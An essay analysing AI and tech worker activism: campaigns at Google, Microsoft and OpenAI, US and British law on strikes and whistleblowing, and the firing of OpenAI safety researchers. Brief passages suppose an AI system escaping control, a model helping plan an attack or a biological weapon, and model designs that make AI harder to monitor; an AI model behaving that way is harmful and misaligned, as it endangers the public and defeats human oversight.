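These scores are opinions from at most eight people, only five of whom rated the full set. Very few had seen a strike at a large technology company, so their confidence in strikes is based mostly on other industries. The Microsoft case does support their confidence in leaks, at least when a newspaper can show that a company's denial was wrong.

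The raters also thought highly of leaving to build a competing product. Abdalla argues that a company with better morals puts the company its founders left at a disadvantage when that company behaves badly. In AI this can make things worse. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and created another lab in the race. A competitor helps people who object to a particular customer much more than it helps people who think every lab is moving too fast.

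Abdalla concludes that tech workers need a "radical flank", a group whose tougher demands and tactics make moderate campaigners look reasonable. The research on this is mixed. Some studies find that radicals raise support for moderates, and one finds that violent radicals increase repression without necessarily setting the cause back. Abdalla includes sabotage and violence among the possible tactics. Sabotage would be wrong, and for people worried about AI safety it would also be self-defeating, because damaging monitoring or security systems could cause the accidents they fear. A strike that leaves those systems running would be radical enough by this industry's standards.

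### Why leverage fell

Google's staff lost influence between 2018 and 2026 partly because managers learned from Maven. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over that project, told Fortune that the company afterwards closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which employees had used to find out who agreed with them. The 2024 firings then made open protest riskier, and layoffs made it harder to find another job.

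The share of staff who signed also fell sharply. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in the spring of 2018, so the Maven petition's 4,600 signatures came from more than 5 per cent of them. The company now has about 190,000, and the April 2026 letter eventually drew about 1,000 signatures, or roughly 0.5 per cent. Matching the Maven petition's share would have taken about 10,000. The share was probably much higher among the people who build Gemini, who would also matter most in a stoppage, but managers had no sign that a stoppage was coming.

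Military work has also become harder to separate from other work. Maven was a distinct project that some engineers could decline to join. The 2026 deal covers Gemini, so refusing to help the military might now mean refusing to work on Google's main product.

Rivals and the government have made it harder for a company to refuse military work. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted terms like Google's, which let Google argue that its refusal would make no difference. When Anthropic did refuse, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk and ordered military contractors to stop using its products within six months. Google had faced no comparable punishment for leaving Maven. In 2018 a petition was enough to make Google give up a small contract, but a petition may have little influence on a company facing a threat like that.

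The scarcity of top researchers has held up best of Belfield's five factors, but the 2026 campaigns made little use of it. Most signers promised nothing beyond their signature, and a company loses nothing if an irreplaceable researcher signs a letter and keeps working.

### What the successes have in common

In the campaigns that won something, managers could meet the demand with a single decision. Google let one contract expire and changed one term of employment, Microsoft switched off services for one customer, and OpenAI's board reinstated Sam Altman. But opponents of Nimbus and the 2026 Pentagon deal also made specific demands and lost, so a specific demand may be necessary but is not enough.

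The successful campaigns differ from the failed ones more clearly in how much the employer stood to lose by agreeing. Google lost little by dropping Maven, a small contract, or by ending forced arbitration. Unit 8200 was one of Microsoft's many customers. OpenAI would have lost far more by refusing its staff than by agreeing. By contrast, Nimbus was a long contract with a clause against withdrawal, and the Pentagon deal was with a customer that had just punished a company for refusing.

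Most of the successful campaigns also had powerful outside help, from newspapers, investors or the #MeToo movement, so it is harder to tell what the employees achieved by themselves. But the pattern is useful to organisers, because staff have a better chance when the company is already in trouble with the public than when they act alone.

None of the eight campaigns persuaded a company to give up or slow down its main product. Eight famous cases are too few to establish a rule, and the list may leave out quiet successes because managers who drop a project early seldom announce why. Demanding an outside review of one training run is closer to the demands that succeeded than demanding a pause in all capability research, although a lab would lose more by agreeing to the review than Google lost by dropping Maven.

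Workers who object to military use also face the problem that the customer can go to another company, as the Pentagon did in 2018 and Unit 8200 apparently did in 2025. Staff at Google and OpenAI understood this in February 2026 and wrote to both companies at once. Their letter would have been much harder to ignore if the signers had also promised to stop work together when either company agreed to a deal.

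## What the law protects and what refusal costs

If staff at Google and OpenAI had made that promise and kept it, American law would probably have let both companies dismiss them. Labour law in the United States and Britain mostly protects people who act over their own pay and treatment. Researchers who stop work because they fear for other people have weaker rights, which depend heavily on what they demand and how they stop.

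### Acting together in the United States

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to form unions and to take other "concerted" action for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven non-union machinists walked out of a bitterly cold workshop, and the Supreme Court upheld an order giving them their jobs back. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, often changes its interpretation of the Act as presidents appoint new members. OnLabor (2023) reported that the board had widened its definition of concerted activity by reversing a 2019 decision, and a later board could narrow it again.

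The words "mutual aid or protection" are a bigger obstacle for AI researchers. In 2004 the board ruled that the Act did not protect two nurses' call to a state hotline about the heat in their nursing home, because they were worried about the residents and not about their own working conditions. A researcher who fears that a model will hurt the public is in much the same position. She would have a stronger claim to protection if she and her colleagues also objected to something about their jobs, such as deadlines that leave no time for testing.

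Criticising the product in public is risky too. In 1949 technicians at a North Carolina television station were in a dispute with their employer, mainly over whether an arbitrator should review dismissals. They handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes but did not mention the dispute. The station fired them, and in 1953 the Supreme Court agreed that they had been disloyal. Researchers who call their employer's model dangerous without connecting the criticism to a dispute over working conditions could lose protection in the same way.

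In the United States, a research strike, in which staff halt capability research but keep the monitoring going, has less legal protection than a full walkout, even though it is the mildest kind of stoppage. Workers may stop work altogether, but the National Labor Relations Board has long held that they may not stay at their posts on full pay and choose which parts of the job to do. In *Elk Lumber* (1950), it upheld the dismissal of men who loaded railway wagons more slowly after a pay cut. Strikers could walk out completely and offer to provide emergency cover, but they would need the company's agreement.

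A political strike has little protection either. After many workers left work to join immigration protests in 2006, the NLRB's chief lawyer advised that employers could discipline people who stop work over something the employer does not control. Under this advice, employers could discipline researchers who strike to make Congress regulate AI. Google controls whether it sells to the Pentagon, but the sale is not clearly a working condition.

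Unions also risk breaking the law against secondary boycotts, which bars them from pressuring a neutral company to stop dealing with someone else. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and the Supreme Court ruled two years later that this was an illegal secondary boycott. A union that struck to make Google stop working for the Pentagon could face the same charge and a claim for damages. It would argue that Google isn't neutral, since the dispute is about what Google itself builds. That seems a good argument, but no court has tested it.

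### What an American company must discuss

Once most staff choose a union, the company has to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". Under *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), either side may raise other subjects, but neither may hold up an agreement over them. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company need not bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons. An AI company very likely would not have to bargain over which customers it takes or how soon it trains its next model, either.

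The company must still bargain over how such decisions affect its staff. If a union asks that nobody face discipline for declining to work on weapons, it has a reasonable case that managers must discuss the request, because discipline is a standard subject of bargaining. It has a much weaker case if it asks the company to end the weapons contract.

Unions have already won contract terms on AI this way. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI terms. At Politico, reporters forced managers into arbitration over inaccurate AI tools that the newsroom had introduced without the union's permission, and the managers dismantled the tools. The reporters were defending their own working conditions, but readers also benefited. AI researchers could look for demands that likewise concern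 their working conditions and benefit the public, such as a minimum time for safety testing.

Matt Bruenig, an American labour lawyer who used to work for the National Labor Relations Board, is fairly hopeful about a union at a frontier AI lab. In autumn 2026 a forum writer argued that such a union was unpromising because of the limits on bargaining, the exclusion of supervisors and the risks to strikers. Bruenig largely disagreed, and the writer came to think that a union was possible.

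The Act does not protect supervisors, so a company may fire them for joining a strike, but the legal definition is narrower than the everyday one. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), the board held that directing others counts only if the person is accountable for how those others perform. Someone who leads a research project and gives technical advice may therefore still be an employee under the Act. Someone who directs fifty AI agents and no people is not a supervisor, because the agents aren't employees.

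Courts also deny the law's protection to managers who make company policy. This could exclude the people whose absence would delay a model most, such as a research lead who decides which training runs go ahead. But these people are also the hardest to replace, so they need that protection least.

### Permanent replacement

Telegraph operators at Mackay Radio's San Francisco office went on strike in 1935, and the company brought in operators from other cities. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court said that an employer may let replacements keep the jobs after the strike ends. The employer may not fire the strikers for striking. They remain employees and can reclaim their old jobs when those jobs open up, but that may take years.

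The rule covers economic strikes, those over pay, conditions or other demands. People who strike because their employer has broken labour law can have their jobs back as soon as they offer to return, even if the company has to dismiss their replacements. If a lab illegally fired an organiser and 200 colleagues walked out in protest, their jobs would be much safer than if they had walked out to demand an outside safety review.

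It is unclear how the *Mackay* rule would apply to a company that gave the strikers' work to AI. Unlike a human replacement, an AI agent won't resign and leave a vacancy. The company could say that the jobs no longer exist, and the strikers would reply that it had abolished them to punish them for striking. Judges would probably look at whether the company had planned the change before the dispute.

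Enforcing these rights takes time. GlobalLogic, a contractor whose workers check the output of Google's AI, fired a prominent union organiser in February 2025. He and others complained to the NLRB, but The Nation (2025) reported that they had little legal recourse because President Trump had incapacitated the agency. For most of that year, the board had too few members to decide cases.

### Dangerous work

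Section 502 of the U.S. Labor Management Relations Act of 1947 covers employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions". Their stoppage does not count as a strike, so it does not violate a no-strike agreement, and the company may not permanently replace them. At first reading, the provision seems to fit researchers who refuse work over AI safety.

The Supreme Court set the standard of proof in *Gateway Coal* (1974), after miners refused to work under foremen who had falsified records of the airflow underground. It held that workers need "ascertainable, objective evidence" of the danger, not just an honest fear. Workers at a Tennessee factory that made depleted uranium ammunition struck over radiation in 1981 and tried to meet this standard. The National Labor Relations Board decided in their favour 18 years later, but a federal appeals court refused to enforce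 the decision in 2002.

Section 502 is very unlikely to protect people who stop work out of fear for the public, since its text refers to conditions "at the place of employment". An AI system that escaped control might kill the researchers who built it, but they would be in no more danger at their desks than at home, so stopping work would not remove them from it. Researchers who share a laboratory with a robot that keeps moving when its stop button is pressed would have a much better claim.

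British law goes further on this point. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a company may not dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect "himself or other persons" from a danger that he reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken that he thought was unfit to eat. An appeal tribunal held that "other persons" included customers.

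An engineer might be able to rely on this case if she refused to release a model that she had just seen help plan an attack. Nearly everyone else would have trouble showing that the harm was "imminent". The chef's customers were about to eat the chicken, but a researcher who refuses to start a training run usually fears something that would happen months or years later.

### Strikes and bargaining in Britain

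A British union can lawfully organise a strike only over a trade dispute. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 defines this as a dispute between workers and their own employer that is "wholly or mainly" about certain subjects, including terms and conditions, dismissals, discipline and how the employer divides up work. If a strike is about anything else, the employer can ask a court to stop it and can sue the union for damages.

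*BBC v Hearn* (1977) shows how this applies to objections of conscience. A broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union could have asked for a contract term saying that its members need not take part in broadcasts to South Africa, and that a dispute over that term would have qualified.

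A demand for the right to refuse military projects follows Denning's suggestion closely, but a court might still not accept it as a trade dispute. Lord Cross warned in a 1982 case that a union cannot turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute by asking the employer to add a term about it to the contract. A court would have to decide whether the staff were really arguing about their duties or about the war in Gaza.

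Teachers have done better in court. In 1993 the Court of Appeal allowed a boycott of new national tests because the teachers were objecting mainly to the extra work, although many also disliked the tests as education policy. Ten years later the House of Lords accepted that teachers who refused to teach a disruptive pupil were in a dispute about what their jobs required. AI staff who object to a military contract are mostly not protecting themselves, as both groups of teachers partly were. Their best argument would be that the company hired them for civilian research and then changed the job.

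An individual right to refuse work is therefore the demand most likely to qualify for legal protection, though it may do the least to end the contract. A strike to make Google stop selling to armed forces would do more if it succeeded, but a judge might well forbid it.

The union must also hold a ballot and give the employer notice. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made lawful strikes easier and safer. Since February 2026 the notice period has been ten days instead of fourteen, and a company may not dismiss people for taking part in a lawful strike, however long it lasts. Before then, this protection normally ended after twelve weeks. Compensation for most unfair dismissals is capped at a year's pay or about £120,000, whichever is lower. The government plans to remove this cap in January 2027, which would matter a great deal to someone who earns several times £120,000.

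British law also protects a research strike more than American law does, provided that the strike is open and follows a ballot. Unions often take "action short of a strike", in which members refuse particular tasks, but those members risk losing pay. For about five weeks in 1985, a council officer in London joined colleagues in refusing to answer councillors' questions. He did the rest of his job and needed only about three hours to catch up afterwards. The council had warned that it would not accept partial work, and the Court of Appeal decided in *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989) that the council owed him nothing for the five weeks.

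A union can strike over more subjects than it can force an employer to discuss. When a union wins recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee, the company must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. It has to meet the union and follow an agreed or imposed procedure, but it doesn't have to accept any proposal. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind argues this duty doesn't cover its choice of contracts and technologies, and DeepMind is largely right about what the law requires.

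One DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that staff hoped for a role in ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even a seat on Alphabet's board. Union recognition would not oblige Google to discuss any of this. Staff could still strike over some subjects that Google had lawfully refused to discuss, such as their own duties.

The table summarises how the two countries treat the main kinds of refusal. Courts have not decided most of these questions for AI researchers.

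| Action | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Walkout over the staff's own conditions | Protected, but the company may hire permanent replacements | Protected after a ballot and notice |
| Walkout to end a military contract | Probably unprotected | Probably not a trade dispute |
| Open refusal of some tasks | Usually unprotected | Can be lawful after a ballot, but may cost all pay |
| Secret slowdown | Unprotected | Unprotected |
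| Joint resignation | Lawful, with no right to return | Lawful with proper notice, and no right to return |

### Whistleblowing is not refusal

Most whistleblowing laws protect people for reporting wrongdoing or danger but not for refusing to work, even when the same person does both. Suppose a safety tester finds that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon. The law may protect her if she reports this to the authorities. If she then declines to run the next test, she usually has to rely on something other than whistleblowing law for protection.

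California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most relevant American law because so many frontier labs have their headquarters in the state. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but not proof. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

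The law has two large gaps. It covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a capability researcher who happens to discover a danger. It also protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers or the public. Coxon, a capability researcher who published his warning online, would have had trouble claiming protection for both reasons if he had still been at Anthropic.

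An older California law does bar employers from punishing anyone for refusing to take part in something illegal. SB 53 forbids developers to make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the older law would protect a researcher who refused to write one. It would not protect her if she refused to work on an ordinary training run, because training a powerful model is legal.

The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) described an open letter that asked AI companies to let researchers raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while much of what worried them was not yet illegal.

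Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect people who report substantial dangers to public safety or breaches of the law, and would bar employers from making staff sign these rights away. Congress has not passed the bill, and even if it did, a researcher would have no general right to stop doing work she considers dangerous.

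British whistleblowing law protects any worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest. Reports to the employer or a regulator qualify most easily. Reports to the press are harder to qualify, because the worker must usually have tried another channel first or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

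OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety, around the start of October 2026. None of them had refused work, but their case matters to people who might, because it shows how little an outsider can find out when a company and its safety staff disagree about why someone was dismissed.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say they acted within the company's working norms and did not leak a story about model designs that make AI harder to monitor. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI brought in to examine the attack on Hugging Face. They say the rules for that investigation were still developing as it went on, and that he tried to follow them. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models monitorable,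 and says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang, by contrast, had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but that nobody did. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. ABC News quotes Balesni's view that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

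OpenAI rejects this. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. It said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published enough detail for anyone to check its account.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says that OpenAI suspected leaks of model designs to an outside expert. It also says police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, which would make any company nervous about its secrets. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on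 in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Such messages are consistent with a leak, but people who work on security often use them out of habit. The three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

Both sides may be sincere. Safety researchers were used to talking freely with outside experts, and managers may have decided that this had become too dangerous. If so, the dispute is over whether OpenAI made its rules clear before enforcing them. The researchers admit in their letter that some rules were unsettled. That makes instant dismissal look harsh, but it also makes it harder to prove that everything they shared was allowed.

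The law might not help the three even if their account is entirely correct. Most Californian employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, so long as the real reason isn't illegal. SB 53 probably covered them as safety staff, and it would protect warnings they gave to managers or the authorities, but METR and a friend at another research organisation are neither.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking what the three had shared, why it justified dismissal and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, Constantin reports. Staff would be unwise to rely on such a promise without a written rule stating which outside groups they may talk to.

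Organisers also have reason to worry about phone checks. Critics cited in *Belaboring the Algorithm* argue that employer surveillance can violate the National Labor Relations Act if it makes staff afraid to take protected action. But a research strike or a pledge to stop building AI may not be protected, in which case the argument would not apply. People discussing either should use their own devices and leave out confidential details of their work.

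### Shares and visas

Frontier labs give researchers much of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, gradually over several years. Suppose a grant of $4 million vests evenly over four years. If the researcher leaves after 18 months, she keeps $1.5 million and loses $2.5 million.

A strike costs a researcher far less than dismissal would. If she earns a salary of $500,000 a year, a two-week strike costs her about $19,000. If dismissal would cost her $2.5 million and she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the company will fire her for striking, her expected loss rises by $250,000. Most of her financial risk therefore comes from the chance of dismissal, which falls when many people strike together. A union could reduce the risk further by negotiating for shares to keep vesting during a dispute.

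Employees leaving OpenAI could once lose all their vested shares, which they had already earned, if they refused to sign an exit agreement. The journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement in 2024, in a passage reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison. It banned leavers from criticising the company for life. OpenAI dropped the threat to their shares within days of Piper's report and released most former employees from the ban.

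The main danger for foreign staff is losing the right to stay. Someone in the United States on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days after their job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. But under federal immigration rules, striking does not by itself break the visa's conditions, so a foreign researcher who strikes is much safer than one who resigns, as long as the company doesn't dismiss her. Britain similarly lets sponsored workers take unpaid time off for lawful industrial action.

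Sixty days is a short time to find a new visa sponsor, although a well-known AI researcher could probably find one in a week. The sponsor most likely to hire her quickly is another frontier lab, which doesn't help if she has just left one in protest. Some forum users suggest that safety charities could offer jobs to people who resign together, but the jobs would have to be real, and few charities could hire fifty highly paid researchers in two months.

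DeepMind also makes some senior researchers spend up to a year on paid leave before they can join a rival, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). This is frustrating for anyone who wants to keep doing research, but it makes resigning in protest cheaper because Google keeps paying the researcher. It also stops them from immediately improving a competitor's models. California does not enforce such restrictions, so a researcher who leaves a lab there can start at a rival the next day.

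### DeepMind's lifetime gag

DeepMind has a lifetime non-disparagement clause, and Liguori found none as restrictive at any other frontier lab. She broke the clause by criticising Google after she left. She had been ready to lose her job over her activism, but told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that "being sued by Google is different".

*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Many doubted that Google would or could ever use it. One said that even an unenforceable clause works, because its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

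The doubts about enforcement have some basis, because under British law a contract cannot stop a worker from making a protected whistleblowing report. But that protection may not cover opinion, which is much of what a protester wants to say. An engineer who reveals that a model failed a safety test may well be protected, but she may not be if she calls her old employer complicit in genocide.

Breese reports that in the first week of November an executive told British staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise Google after they leave. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) adds that Google will ease the terms for new hires.

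Until Google makes its planned changes to existing contracts, people who signed them are protected only by an executive's assurance. Suing someone after that assurance would embarrass Google, and a British court might not allow it. But the assurance covers only people who have left. The employees a union most needs, those who stay and criticise the company in public, can still face discipline.
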